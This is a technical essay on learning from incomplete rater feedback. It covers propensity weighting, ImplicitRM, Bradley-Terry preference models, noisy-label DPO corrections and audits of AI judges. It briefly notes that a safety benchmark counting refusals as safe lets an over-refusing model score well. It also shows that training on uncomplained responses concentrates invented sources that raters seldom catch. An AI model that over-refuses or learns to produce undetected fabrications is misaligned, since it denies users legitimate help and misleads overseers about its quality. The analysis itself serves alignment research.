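If raters report a quarter of the errors in long answers, each complaint about a long answer represents four flawed answers on average, one reported and three unreported. *Beyond the Selected Completely At Random Assumption* turns this into training weights. A complaint with propensity e, the probability that a rater reports the flaw, counts as 1/e flawed answers and 1 − 1/e sound ones. A silent answer counts as one sound answer. At e = 0.25, a complaint counts as 4 flawed answers and −3 sound ones. The −3 offsets the three unreported flawed answers that the method counted as sound.

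These weights are right on average for every response. If there are no false complaints, a sound response never draws a complaint, so it always counts as sound. A flawed response with e = 0.25 draws a complaint a quarter of the time. Its average weight as flawed is 0.25 × 4 = 1, and its average weight as sound is 0.25 × (−3) + 0.75 × 1 = 0.

Suppose raters complain about 40 of 500 short answers and 40 of 500 long ones, but report half of the flaws in short answers and only a fifth of those in long ones.

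| Answers | Complaints | Propensity | Total weight as flawed | Total weight as sound | Flaw rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 40 | 0.5 | 40 × 2 = 80 | 460 − 40 × 1 = 420 | 16% |
| Long | 40 | 0.2 | 40 × 5 = 200 | 460 − 40 × 4 = 300 | 40% |

A developer who assumed that raters report every flaw at the same rate would conclude that short and long answers are equally good. If the reporting propensities were equal, these weights would give the same loss as the unbiased risk estimator for that case.

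If the assumed propensity is too low, the estimated number of flaws is too high by the same factor, and vice versa. If 200 responses are flawed and their true propensity is 0.25, a developer who uses 0.125 will estimate about 400 flaws, and one who uses 0.5 will estimate about 100. Only the propensities of flawed responses matter, because sound responses draw no complaints to weight.

### When one complaint counts as fifty

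When raters report a flaw only 2% of the time (e = 0.02), each complaint counts as 50 flawed responses and −49 sound ones. If 200 responses have the flaw, raters will file about four complaints, and one more or one fewer changes the estimated number of flawed responses by 50. The standard deviation of that estimate is about 99, compared with about 24 at e = 0.25.

The paper gives a limit on how far the estimated loss can be from the true one, but this limit doesn't depend on e, the probability that a flaw is reported, so it can't hold for rarely reported flaws. If e = 0.02 and a model calls all of 200 flawed responses sound, the true error is 1. Under the published limit, the estimate should be within 0.10 of that 95% of the time, but its standard deviation is about 0.5.

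Large negative weights also make neural networks' memorising problem with the unbiased risk estimator worse. If a network assigns a 99.9% probability of being flawed to a response that received one of these complaints, the weighted log loss for that response is about 50 × 0.001 − 49 × 6.9 = −338.

A common remedy is clipping, which sets a minimum for the propensity. Suppose 50 responses cite invented sources and raters have a 2% chance of reporting each one. More than a third of the time, they will report none, and the estimate will be zero with or without clipping. Without clipping, each complaint counts as 50 flaws, and the estimate is right on average, with a typical error of about 49. If the developer treats any propensity below 0.04 as 0.04, each complaint counts as 25 flaws. The typical error falls to about 35, but the average estimate falls to 25, half the true number.

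Clipping the weights makes the estimate steadier but undercounts the flaws that raters are least likely to report. That may be acceptable for awkward phrasing, but auditing more responses would be better for dangerous advice.

Another option is to rescale the weights to a fixed total, as *PUe* (2026) proposes. If an audit shows that about 200 responses are flawed, the developer can scale the complaints' weights to add up to 200. An extra complaint about a rarely reported flaw then changes the estimated mix of flaws but not their total number.

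Doubly robust estimators combine weights with a model's predictions, and are right on average if either the weights or the predictions are right. They suit audits particularly well. Suppose a model predicts that a silent response is flawed with probability 0.3, and an auditor checks each silent response with probability 0.1. The estimate for each response is:

estimate = prediction + (1 if audited, otherwise 0)/0.1 × (audit result − prediction)

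An unaudited response counts as 0.3 of a flaw. An audited one counts as 0.3 + 10 × 0.7 = 7.3 if it is flawed and 0.3 − 10 × 0.3 = −2.7 if it is sound. If 20% of these responses are flawed, the average is 0.9 × 0.3 + 0.1 × (0.2 × 7.3 + 0.8 × −2.7) = 0.2, which matches the true rate even though the model predicted 0.3. If the model had been right, the corrections would have averaged zero, even if we had used the wrong audit probability.

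This correction needs checked examples of both sound and flawed responses, but a complaint log contains no confirmed sound ones. A developer who uses silent responses in their place puts the original mistake of treating silent responses as sound back into the data.

### Missing clicks in recommender systems

Systems that recommend songs or products have a similar problem, because a user who doesn't click on something may dislike it or may never have seen it. In 2008, Hu, Koren and Volinsky gave clicks a higher "confidence" weight than missing clicks. *Modeling User Exposure in Recommendation* (Liang, McInerney and colleagues, 2015) describes this weighting as effective but heuristic.

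Confidence weights still count unreported flaws as sound responses. If 40 of 100 responses are flawed and raters report a quarter of the flawed ones, there are 10 complaints and 90 silent responses. Giving each complaint a weight of 4 and each silent response a weight of 1 produces totals of 40 flawed and 90 sound, so a model learns a flaw rate of 31% instead of 40%. Propensity weights subtract the 30 unreported flaws from the sound total, which leaves 40 flawed and 60 sound. *Unbiased Recommender Learning from Missing-Not-At-Random Implicit Feedback* (Saito, Yaginuma and colleagues, 2019) proves that confidence weights are biased unless users have seen every item.

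Liang and colleagues instead estimate whether the user saw each item. Write μ for the chance that the user saw it and r for the chance of a click if so. By Bayes' rule:

P(seen given no click) = μ(1 − r) / [μ(1 − r) + 1 − μ]

Their model replaces 1 − r with the height of a bell curve, but the idea is the same. With μ = 0.5, an unclicked song has only a 9% chance of having been seen if the listener would almost certainly have clicked on it (r = 0.9), and a 47% chance if they would probably have skipped it (r = 0.1). The algorithm weights each missing click by this probability, updates its estimates of what the user likes, and repeats. On data about music, scientific papers, bookmarks and venue visits, it matched or beat the confidence weights.

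Other information can improve the estimate of what a user saw. An unvisited restaurant in New York reveals more about a New Yorker's taste than one in Las Vegas. Likewise, if a chat page records scrolling, a developer can give more weight to silence from users who reached the end of an answer.

However, the model can also keep its own mistakes from being corrected. Suppose it wrongly predicts that users who read a certain kind of answer will almost always complain. It will then treat silence as a sign that users didn't read the answer and give that silence little weight, so thousands of satisfied readers might barely change the prediction. Liang and colleagues found that results were very sensitive to the assumed chance of exposure, which is another reason to measure it where possible.

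Saito and colleagues point out another bias. The exposure model gives the most weight to popular items, which users are most likely to have seen, so it predicts poorly for rare ones. They derive an unbiased loss and a clipped version of it, and report that their method improves predictions, especially for rare items.

### ImplicitRM step by step

ImplicitRM, the method that Wang and colleagues designed for copied answers and other signs of approval, applies these ideas to reward models. Restated for complaints, with "flawed" in place of "liked", it works as follows:

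1. A language model with fixed parameters converts each prompt and response into a list of numbers.
2. Two small neural networks take these numbers as input. One estimates the flaw probability p, and the other estimates the propensity e.
3. The method uses p and e to calculate how likely each response is to belong to each of four groups.
4. It uses these probabilities as weights to update both networks, then recalculates them for the next batch.

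The table shows the four groups for a response with p = 0.4 and e = 0.3.

| Group | Probability before feedback | Probability given silence |
|---|---|---|
| Flawed, and the rater would report it | pe = 0.12 | 0 |
| Flawed, but the rater would not report it | p(1 − e) = 0.28 | 0.32 |
| Sound, and the rater would have reported a flaw | (1 − p)e = 0.18 | 0.20 |
| Sound, and the rater would not have reported a flaw | (1 − p)(1 − e) = 0.42 | 0.48 |

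Silence rules out the first group, so the method divides the other three probabilities by their total, 0.88. The silent response then counts as flawed with weight 0.32 and sound with weight 0.68 when training the first network. It counts as "would report" with weight 0.20 and "would not report" with weight 0.80 when training the second. A response with a complaint certainly belongs to the first group, so it has full weight in both networks.

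The method assumes no complaints are false. Wang and colleagues acknowledge the equivalent limitation for approval, where a user may copy an answer by mistake.

### Results with simulated silence

Wang and colleagues tested ImplicitRM on three public collections of rated responses: HelpSteer, UltraFeedback and PKU-SafeRLHF. They divided the ratings into positive and negative, then hid some of the positive labels to imitate users who gave no feedback. The table shows how well each method's scores predicted the original labels. An R² of 1 means perfect prediction, and 0 means no better than always predicting the average.

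| Method | HelpSteer | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silence counts as a negative label | 0.118 | 0.146 | 0.554 |
| Plain inverse-propensity weighting | 0.055 | 0.148 | 0.591 |
| Plain doubly robust | 0.103 | 0.231 | 0.501 |
| Non-negative PU loss | 0.279 | 0.467 | 0.647 |
| ImplicitRM | 0.311 | 0.521 | 0.787 |

ImplicitRM did much better than counting silence as a negative label, which for complaints would mean treating every item without one as sound. Its advantage over the non-negative PU loss, which assumes equal propensities, was smaller. Plain inverse-propensity weighting did worse than the simplest method on HelpSteer, and the plain doubly robust method did worse on two of the three collections. Wang and colleagues explain that these two methods usually need explicit positive and negative labels, and that in these tests both methods treated unlabelled responses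 as negative.

The simulation may not have tested what happens when propensities vary. According to the paper's appendix, every positive response initially had a signal, and the researchers then hid signals at random to adjust the share of positive responses that had one. That would give all positive responses the same propensity, which is what SCAR assumes. If so, the results are not evidence that ImplicitRM can handle flaws that raters report at different rates.

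When Wang and colleagues froze the propensity network, R² on HelpSteer fell from 0.311 to 0.219. They take this as evidence that propensities vary, but a frozen network could have the wrong propensity for every item, which would also lower the score.

Finally, they used the reward models to train two small language models, which they tested on harmful requests. One of these, Qwen2.5-7B, scored 0.926 for safety on the HarmBench test after training with ImplicitRM and 0.838 after training with the simplest method. Another AI model, DeepSeek-V3.2, judged the answers and had instructions to count refusals as safe, so a model that refused too many harmless requests could still score well.

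### Could the two estimates be swapped?

Wang and colleagues prove that their loss is unbiased if the group probabilities are correct, but during training those probabilities come from the two networks' estimates. In the example with p = 0.4 and e = 0.3, the predicted complaint rate is 12%. If the networks instead estimate p = 0.3 and e = 0.4, that rate is still 12%, but the estimated probability that a silent response is flawed falls from 0.32 to 0.3 × 0.6/0.88 = 0.20.

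The published method doesn't seem to rule out the swap. The two networks have the same structure and receive the same input. If we exchange p and e, the second and third silent groups trade places, and so do the two networks' losses. Training therefore doesn't favor either arrangement.

The problem goes beyond the swap. Consider a large set of responses with the same features and a complaint rate of 12%. If pe = 0.12, the average target for p in the next update is:

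pe + (1 − pe) × p(1 − e)/(1 − pe) = pe + p(1 − e) = p

The target for e is likewise e, so any pair of estimates whose product is 0.12 does not change. The method would put the flawed share of silent responses at 77% with p = 0.8 and e = 0.15, but at zero with p = 0.12 and e = 1. If both networks started with identical parameters, they would receive identical updates, and both estimates could settle at √0.12, or about 0.35, which would make the flawed share 26%.

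ImplicitRM nevertheless predicted the hidden labels fairly well, so its preference and propensity estimates can't have been badly swapped in those tests. But a method can improve R² without finding the right propensities. Suppose users signal approval for a quarter of the responses they like. A model that counts silence as dislike would give even a response they are certain to like a score of about 0.25. If the preference and propensity estimates both settled at the square root of 0.25, the score would be 0.5, which is closer to the true value of 1 but still wrong. Wang and colleagues report accuracy only for the preference network, so it's unclear how much of the gain comes from correct propensities.

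*Beyond the Selected Completely At Random Assumption* warned about a loss that uses the same weights for hidden positives. If a model predicts that every response is flawed, the formula treats every silent response as flawed too, and the loss is zero. ImplicitRM holds the weights fixed during each update, so a network can't lower its loss by changing them directly. But holding them fixed doesn't determine which pair of estimates is right.

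Stronger assumptions can narrow the choice. *Joint empirical risk minimization for instance-dependent positive-unlabeled data* (2023) calls separating the two functions "clearly impossible in general" and assumes that both are logistic, so each turns a weighted sum of features into a probability along an S-shaped curve. In *Double logistic regression approach to biased positive-unlabeled data*, Furmańczyk, Mielniczuk and colleagues (2022) prove that this assumption leaves only two solutions, the correct one and one with the two functions swapped. They choose between these solutions by assuming that the flaw probability has larger coefficients than the propensity. That seems hard to justify for complaints, since features such as length or a confident tone could affect reporting more than they affect quality. The proof also doesn't cover ImplicitRM's more flexible networks.

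A more practical solution is to give the two estimators different information. *Beyond the Selected Completely At Random Assumption* argues that the propensity has to depend on fewer features than the classifier. A developer might let the propensity depend only on the rater, the form and the length of the answer, and let the flaw estimate also use the answer's content. Within each combination of rater, form and length, the propensity is constant, so the developer can use methods that assume SCAR. These methods still need an assumption or an audit to set the scale.

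Because there are often too many combinations to analyse separately, the paper trains the two models together, updating each in turn. This joint method did better than methods that assume SCAR in tests on eight datasets with propensities between 0.2 and 0.8, where the researchers specified which features affected reporting. Counting silence as a negative label also sometimes beat the SCAR methods, which can find the right number of positives but misidentify which items are positive.

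The paper calls its estimated propensities very accurate when their mean squared error is below 0.1. That threshold is too generous, because guessing 0.5 for every propensity would have given an error of at most 0.09. Many of the errors were much closer to zero than that, so the method did learn something.

*PUe* reports that this approach can either underestimate propensities or give labelled items propensities near 1 and unlabelled items propensities near 0. In the second case, each complaint counts as about one flawed response and no sound ones, which is the same as counting silence as approval.

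An audit can often show which estimates are right. In a check of 200 silent responses from the example, a developer would find about 64 flawed if the original estimates are right, about 41 if the values of p and e should be swapped, and about 155 if p = 0.8 and e = 0.15. The developer should repeat the check for each important kind of response, because the estimates could be right for one and wrong for another.

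### Auditing AI judges

Two papers from June 2026 apply PU learning to language models that judge which of two answers is better. In both, the "unlabelled" items are comparisons that an AI has judged but no human has checked. The statistical problem is similar to that of missing complaints, because some of the unchecked verdicts are wrong, but here no person has had the chance to object.

*Quantifying and Auditing LLM Evaluation via Positive-Unlabeled Learning* (Zhang, Ding and colleagues, 2026) presents a method called PUAUDIT. A pretrained reward model converts the two answers in each comparison into lists of numbers, and the difference between the lists gives the direction from the worse answer to the better one. PUAUDIT compares the directions from the judge's unchecked verdicts with those from comparisons that people have judged. It matches the unchecked verdicts most similar to the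 human ones and reverses those that match poorly. The share it tries to match is based on how often the judge agrees with people in a separate sample.

The method's guarantees assume that human-preferred improvements all point in roughly the same direction, that wrong verdicts point in clearly different directions, and that superficial qualities such as length are almost unrelated to the direction of quality. The last assumption is doubtful, because people often reward long answers, and a reward model trained on their choices may do so too. In the tests, the checked comparisons were also chosen at random, although the paper's motivation is that people check some kinds of answer more than others.

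With Mistral-7B as the judge, PUAUDIT raised agreement with people on all six types of question, by 8 to 26 percentage points. The largest gain was from 37.6% to 63.5%, but each comparison had only two possible verdicts, so reversing all the judge's original verdicts would have given 62.4%. With Qwen2.5-7B, agreement rose on four types and fell by less than a point on two. With Llemma-7B, it rose slightly on two types and fell by 12 points on another, which had only 172 comparisons.

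In *AURA* (Zhang, Hung and colleagues, 2026), people confirm or overturn the judge's verdicts, which gives the method known examples of both right and wrong verdicts. Ordinary PU learning lacks these. AURA trains a network to predict whether people would agree with each verdict, adjusts uncertain predictions using similar comparisons, chooses more comparisons for people to check, and repeats the process.

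The paper proves that this process converges, but the proof assumes that changes in the estimates shrink from round to round, apart from small disturbances. The proof is therefore little evidence that the process converges on the right answers. In simulations, AURA raised accuracy from 73.8% to between 84.2% and 85.4%, including when the chance of a human check depended on the comparison's features.

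On real coding questions, GPT-5.4's verdicts agreed with people 63.9% of the time. AURA raised this to 67.2% with about 101 human checks. Four standard methods lowered agreement, even with 590 checks. For Qwen2.5-7B, AURA raised agreement from 53.7% to 77.7% with about 279 checks, though results varied by almost 10 points between runs.

In another test, with Gemini 2.5 Flash as the judge, AURA raised agreement from 63.6% to 66.9%. Choosing the human checks at random still gave 66.4%, so most of the gain didn't depend on how they were chosen. The step that spreads evidence between similar comparisons mattered far more. Without it, every version did worse than the unaided judge, with agreement between 40% and 53%.

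A developer could try the same approach on complaint data by provisionally labeling each item that drew no complaint as sound, then having auditors confirm or correct some of those labels. The developer should choose some of the audited items at random and keep them out of training, to test whether the corrections have made the labels better or worse.

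## What a choice between two responses leaves unsaid

Comparison data records only which of two responses a rater preferred. Unlike ratings of single responses, it has no label on each response for an auditor to correct. The preferred response may still be bad. If both responses cite an invented source, the rater has to choose one anyway, and the record will contain no complaint about the source. A loss doesn't show that the rater found a flaw, because a sound response can lose to a better one.

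### From choices to scores

Developers usually turn these choices into scores with the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. It gives each response a score r and makes the choice depend only on the difference between two scores:

P(A beats B) = 1/(1 + e^(−(rA − rB)))

Two responses with equal scores each have a 50% chance of winning. With a lead of 1 point, the higher-scoring response has a 73% chance, and with a lead of 2 points, 88%. So if raters choose A over B 73% of the time, A's score should be about 1 point higher. A developer trains a reward model by adjusting it until its scores make the recorded choices as probable as possible. DPO's formula for the preference between two responses has the same form.

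Scores of 9 and 8 predict the same choices as scores of −3 and −4, so the choices can't show where acceptable quality begins. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) warns that a reward model trained on comparisons is "not an absolute measurement device".

When two responses share a flaw, the rater's choice between them doesn't show how heavily a reward model should penalize it. Suppose the model deducts w points for an invented source. If both responses have one, both lose w points, and the difference between their scores is the same whatever w is. Only pairs in which just one response has an invented source can help set w. Even then, *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) points out that the choice doesn't record which quality decided it. If winners are often detailed or polite, the reward model may start to reward detail and politeness even where they don't matter.

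*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists the formula's assumptions, including that one number can sum up a response and that it doesn't matter who the rater is, and notes that they often fail in practice. But missed flaws can mislead a reward model even when choices fit the formula perfectly.

### When the flawed response wins

Suppose one response is sound and the other has a flaw but a more attractive style. With probability d, the rater notices the flaw and chooses the sound response. Otherwise the rater judges by style and chooses the flawed response with probability s. The sound response therefore wins with probability:

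P(sound response wins) = d + (1 − d)(1 − s) = 1 − s(1 − d)

At s = 0.7, the sound response wins 51% of the time if d is 0.3, but only 44% if d is 0.2. The flawed response wins more than half the time whenever s(1 − d) is above 0.5, which means:

d < (s − 0.5)/s

| Chance s of choosing the flawed response on style | Flawed response wins on average if d is below | How often the sound response wins at d = 0.2 |
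|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 60% |
| 0.6 | 0.17 | 52% |
| 0.7 | 0.29 | 44% |
| 0.8 | 0.38 | 36% |
| 1.0 | 0.50 | 20% |

If style favours neither response, missed flaws only weaken the signal. If raters act on more than half of all flaws, they choose the sound response more often than not, however attractive the other one is. Flaws that make a response look better damage this kind of data most. An invented source makes a response more attractive because it suggests careful research. Assertive wording can also make a response more attractive, and raters find fewer errors in assertive answers.

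More choices from the same raters make the wrong result more certain. At d = 0.2 and s = 0.7, the flawed response wins a majority of 100 comparisons about 87% of the time, and a majority of 1,000 almost always. Taking the majority vote of three such raters, judging independently, doesn't help either. The sound response then wins 41% of the time, down from 44% with one rater.

A developer can sometimes separate style from quality. Chatbot Arena is a public site where people compare answers from two anonymous models. According to *Similar Models, Broken Odds* (2026), the site's "style control" takes length and formatting into account in each comparison. If some flawed responses are polished and others plain, a similar adjustment could let a reward model learn that raters like polish and dislike the flaw. This adjustment would work less well for invented sources, because the source itself makes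 a response look researched.

### Corrections for random flips

Much of the research on errors in preference data assumes that they happen at random. Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, assume that every recorded choice has the same probability ε, below one half, of being the reverse of the true one. If A would win with probability p without these flips, it wins in the data with probability:

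q = (1 − ε)p + ε(1 − p)

At p = 0.8 and ε = 0.2, A wins 68% of the time. Random flips move the win rate towards 50% but never past it, so the better response still wins more often.

To undo the flips on average, Chowdhury and colleagues change the DPO loss:

corrected loss = [(1 − ε) × loss for the recorded choice − ε × loss for the opposite choice] / (1 − 2ε)

Suppose the model gives the truly preferred response an 80% chance of winning. The ordinary loss is −log 0.8 = 0.22 if the recorded choice is right and −log 0.2 = 1.61 if it is reversed. If 20% of the records are reversed (ε = 0.2), the corrected losses are −0.24 and 2.07, respectively. Their weighted average is 0.8 × (−0.24) + 0.2 × 2.07 ≈ 0.22, the same as the ordinary loss on clean data.

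The correction requires more comparisons as ε rises. Chowdhury and colleagues prove an upper limit on the trained model's error that grows in proportion to 1/(1 − 2ε) and shrinks with the square root of the number of comparisons. Keeping the same limit as at ε = 0 therefore takes about 2.8 times as many comparisons at ε = 0.2 and 25 times as many at ε = 0.4. The proof assumes that the developer knows ε. In practice, the researchers suggest choosing it by cross-validation, trying several values and testing each on data kept out of training.

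Ordinary training can tolerate many randomly flipped labels without correcting for them. *How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?* (Im and Li, 2025) proves that the error can stay near zero at moderate flip rates if the model represents the two kinds of example very differently and has enough examples. When Im and Li trained Llama-3.1-8B on two sets of questions with deliberately reversed labels, accuracy held up longer on the set whose examples were easier to separate. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026), random noise changed 33.6% of 300,000 labels, and the results followed the same scaling trend as with clean labels, though a little less closely.

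### Why a single flip rate doesn't describe missed flaws

Whether raters miss a flaw depends on what is in the responses, and their errors favour the more attractive one. In the example with d = 0.2 and s = 0.7, raters should always choose the sound response, but they choose the flawed one 56% of the time, which is above the one-half limit in Chowdhury and colleagues' model.

An average rate can hide this. Im and Li say their theorem would still apply if flip rates varied between examples, with ε set to the average. Suppose a flaw is hard to see in a tenth of pairs, and raters choose wrongly in 56% of those pairs and 5% of the rest, or about 10% overall. Correcting with ε = 0.1 changes a response's winning probability from q to (q − 0.1)/0.8, so in the pairs with a hard-to-see flaw, the sound response's probability falls from 44% to 42.5%. The correction moves every result away from 50%,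 on the assumption that random errors had pulled it closer, so a result already on the wrong side of 50% gets worse.

*Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) draws the same distinction for biases caused by raters' state when they judge. It argues that neural networks often tolerate random errors but are likely to learn errors that consistently favour one kind of response.

More recent methods let the flip rate vary. Xu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *When Human Preferences Flip*, estimate a rate for each pair from the responses' lengths, the predictability of their wording and the gap between the model's scores for them. If the estimated rate is above one half, training favours the response that lost. But the researchers had distracted raters and tampered records in mind, and their estimate doesn't depend on which response is longer or more polished. They also train the flip estimator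 on what the language model learns early, because networks tend to learn general patterns before they memorise errors. A widespread preference for polished but flawed answers is also a general pattern, so the model could learn it early.

*Metadata-Free Meta-Reweighted Direct Preference Optimization under Noisy Preference Labels* (2026) uses a separate flip rate for each direction. This could describe raters who often choose a polished but flawed response by mistake and seldom make the opposite mistake. But a developer can't determine those rates from the choices alone. If raters choose the sound response over the flawed one 44% of the time, they may slightly prefer the flawed one for good reasons, or they might all choose the sound one if they saw the flaw. Both explanations fit the same data, so the developer again needs checked examples.

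Tests with deliberately reversed labels show that errors can be hard to find without such examples. When researchers reversed 5% of labels on hard pairs, the method in *PLC-DPO* (2026) gave a reversed pair a higher suspicion score than an unreversed one only 29% of the time, which is worse than guessing. With 30% reversed, it did so 59% of the time. In simulations where the errors followed a feature unrelated to quality, *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) reduced the error in the model's learned direction from 0.591 with ordinary DPO to 0.566. The paper concludes that no method can undo reversals on close calls.

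*Learning Where It Matters* (2026) is more encouraging. Its method beat others designed for noisy labels even when the reversed choices created a bias towards shorter answers. But length is easy to measure. Experiments that add errors to human choices also usually treat the original choices as correct, so they can't show whether a method corrects choices in which the raters missed a flaw.

### Letting raters reject both

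The simplest way to record a shared flaw is to add an option for it. Voters on Chatbot Arena can choose either answer, call a tie or say that both are bad. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, studied 1,260,967 votes on pairs of models that never changed. About 17% of the votes were for "both are bad". Without that option, these voters would have had to choose a winner or call a tie.

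In Chen and colleagues' model, voters reject both answers if even the better one falls below a threshold of acceptable quality. This threshold supplies the fixed point that Bradley-Terry scores lack, but only for the flaws voters notice. Suppose each response has one flaw, and a rater notices each flaw independently with probability 0.3. The rater notices both flaws 9% of the time and exactly one 42% of the time. When raters notice only one, they will probably choose the response whose flaw they missed. If the two flaws are alike, spotting one probably helps the rater spot the other, and the rater could notice both as much as 30% of the time.

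The threshold can also change over time. For the same pairs of unchanged models, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by 1.71 percentage points a month between May 2023 and August 2024. It rose among people who kept voting, so new voters don't explain it. The stronger model's share of the decisive votes showed no trend in 2024. Chen and colleagues can't tell whether people began to demand more or to notice more flaws. They removed most of the drift by comparing each model with other unchanged models judged in the same month, which cut the average rise from 1.40 points a month to 0.19. A developer could likewise include some of the same pairs in every batch.

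Collecting these complaints doesn't help a reward model much if the developer deletes them. Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *HelpSteer3-Preference*, had three to five people judge each pair, let them answer "Neither response is valid", and removed every pair that received even one such answer. This keeps some bad responses out of training, but a reward model trained on the remaining pairs doesn't learn what made those responses bad.

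The same team kept only the three ratings of each pair that agreed most. Suppose one of five raters notices a hidden flaw and strongly prefers the sound response, while the other four slightly prefer the flawed one. The filter discards the only rating that reflects the flaw. If each rater independently has a 20% chance of noticing, exactly one of the five will notice about 41% of the time. A developer should have someone read the dissenting rater's reasons before deleting the rating, at least for serious flaws.

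A developer can count "both are bad" votes as complaints about each response and train a separate classifier on them, instead of deleting them. DPO can't use these votes directly because neither response won.

### Rating each response and asking about named flaws

Separate ratings show whether a rater chose between two good responses or two bad ones. Some evidence suggests that the difference matters in training. In *AIR* (2025), models trained on pairs whose winner scored at least 8 did better by 9.35 points overall than models trained on pairs whose winner scored 6 or less, with a similar gap between winner and loser in both sets. *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter* (2026) found a much weaker effect, but it used pairs in which both responses had the same score, so the model had little to learn from either the good pairs or the bad ones.

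Ratings can miss small differences that a comparison would reveal. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026), an AI judge's scores tied on 59.8% of 7,000 pairs, but the tie rate was 3.9% when the judge compared the responses directly. But *Pairwise or Pointwise?* (2025) found that direct comparison makes AI judges give more weight to tone and style. If people do the same, asking for a choice raises s, which is a reason to collect ratings as well.

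Seeing two responses together can also help people find flaws, if they have to mark them. In *Enhancing Human Evaluation in Machine Translation with Comparative Judgment*, Song, Riley and colleagues (2025) had professional translators mark errors in one translation at a time and in two side by side. When two Chinese–English translations contained the same error, the translators marked it consistently 27% of the time in the single view and 68% side by side. For English–German, the figures were 45% and 79%. In the side-by-side view, they also found major accuracy errors in Chinese–English they had missed in the single view. Some of the improvement may come from experience, because the translators did the single-view work a year earlier. Choosing the better translation cost about a third less than marking errors, but left no record of what was wrong.

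Asking raters about specific flaws directs their attention to problems they may neglect when judging a response overall. Hosking and colleagues asked one group of crowd workers whether each response contained any of ten kinds of error, and asked another group to rate its overall quality from 1 to 5. Refusing a reasonable request lowered the overall rating most, while factual errors lowered it much less. A developer who saw only the overall ratings would have underestimated the number of factual errors.

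Even with these questions, the crowd workers underreported factual errors compared with the researchers' own checks of 300 responses. They also reported more factual errors in responses that belonged to a different prompt, although being off topic doesn't make a statement false. A bad overall impression can apparently affect the answers to every question, which raises the rate of false complaints.

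Even if raters notice flaws only modestly more often, a different response can win. If a question about invented sources raises d from 0.2 to 0.4 and s stays at 0.7, the sound response wins 58% of the time instead of 44%. The guidelines in *From Normative Frameworks to Alignment Data* (2026) also cover how raters should use what they find. They list serious errors, including invented quotations and references, that should usually outweigh a response's strengths. Raters can choose "Both Fail" if both responses contain such errors, and "Tie" is only for two good responses.

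### Marking the faulty passages

Raters can also highlight what is wrong, so the developer knows where the flaw is and can build better pairs. In *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans* (CH-Wang, Svegliato and colleagues, 2025), people highlighted passages they liked or disliked and ticked reasons. A language model then rewrote the disliked passages one at a time, and each new version was paired with the one before it and treated as the winner.

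Other people judged the resulting models. The model trained on these pairs had an Elo rating of 1634, compared with 1465 for one trained on ordinary choices. With that gap, it would be expected to win about 73% of direct comparisons. But the test had only 263 comparisons on 40 prompts, and the 95% interval for the gap runs from 4 to 247 points. The test also measured what people preferred, so it doesn't show whether the model made fewer mistakes of the kind people overlook. Highlighting and choosing together took 455 seconds per pair of responses, 9% longer than choosing alone.

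Passages that annotators leave unhighlighted pose the same problem of interpreting silence. CH-Wang and colleagues found almost no agreement among annotators on which exact passages to mark. But they point out that nobody had asked the annotators to mark everything, and that they might well have endorsed marks they didn't make themselves.

Small risks add up over a long response. Suppose 5% of passages are flawed and raters mark 30% of the flawed ones, with no false complaints. An unmarked passage then has a 3.6% chance of being flawed. But if flaws and misses are independent, a response with 20 unmarked passages has about a 51% chance of containing at least one flaw.

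What happens to an unmarked flaw depends on how the developer uses the response. In a pair that differs only in one rewritten passage, the flaw appears in both versions, so training on the pair neither rewards nor penalises it. But CH-Wang and colleagues first trained their model to imitate the fully rewritten responses, which teaches it to reproduce any remaining flaws. The rewriting can also introduce new errors that no rater has seen. A developer who wants to learn from the unmarked passages themselves could first measure how often raters mark the flaws that are there, then treat those passages as unlabelled, as PU-DPO does with unmentioned findings.

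## What training on unreported flaws does to a model and to its feedback

A model trained to imitate responses that raters didn't criticize also learns any unreported flaws in them. Its next responses then contain a different mix of flaws, so the lack of a complaint about a response means something different, even if the same raters work in the same way.

### Keeping only the silent responses

Suppose 700 of 1,000 responses are sound, 200 have a broken table and 100 cite an invented source. Raters report 90% of the broken tables and 10% of the invented sources, and never complain about a sound response. They therefore complain about 180 + 10 = 190 responses. The developer discards these and keeps the other 810, of which 700 are sound, 20 have a broken table and 90 cite an invented source.

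The share of flawed responses has fallen from 30% to 14% (110/810), but invented sources now make up 82% of flaws (90/110), up from a third. If the developer trains the model on the 810 responses and it learns to produce the same mix, raters will report 90% of the 20 broken tables and 10% of the 90 invented sources, or 27 of every 110 flaws. Their average sensitivity will have dropped from 63% to 25%, although they still catch each kind of flaw as often as before. The absence of a complaint will then lower the odds of a flaw by only 25%, down from 63%.

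The table continues the calculation for two more rounds. The last column shows the flaw rate a developer would estimate by measuring the sensitivity once, at 63%, and dividing every later complaint rate by it.

| Rounds of training | Flaw rate | Invented sources as a share of flaws | Average sensitivity | Complaint rate | Flaw rate estimated with the old sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30.0% | 33% | 63% | 19.0% | 30.0% |
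| 1 | 13.6% | 82% | 25% | 3.3% | 5.3% |
| 2 | 10.6% | 98% | 12% | 1.3% | 2.0% |
| 3 | 9.5% | 99.7% | 10% | 1.0% | 1.5% |

After three rounds, complaints have fallen by 95% and flaws by 68%. The developer thinks that one response in 65 is flawed, but the true rate is closer to one in 11. Real training won't reproduce the selected mix this exactly, but the developer will tend to underestimate the flaw rate whenever training removes the flaws that raters report most.

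### When the total number of flaws still falls

The same table also supports filtering on silence. The flaw rate falls in every round, even if the developer knows nothing about invented sources. With a fixed supply of responses, filtering lowers the flaw rate whenever d exceeds f.

A particular kind of flaw can still become more common, because its share grows whenever its sensitivity is below the overall complaint rate, here 19%. Invented sources rise from 10% of all responses to 11.1% after the first round. If an invented source does as much harm as a broken table, the first round cuts total harm by more than half. Total harm rises only if an invented source is at least 16 times as harmful, which is implausible for a history quiz but easy to imagine for a drug dosage.

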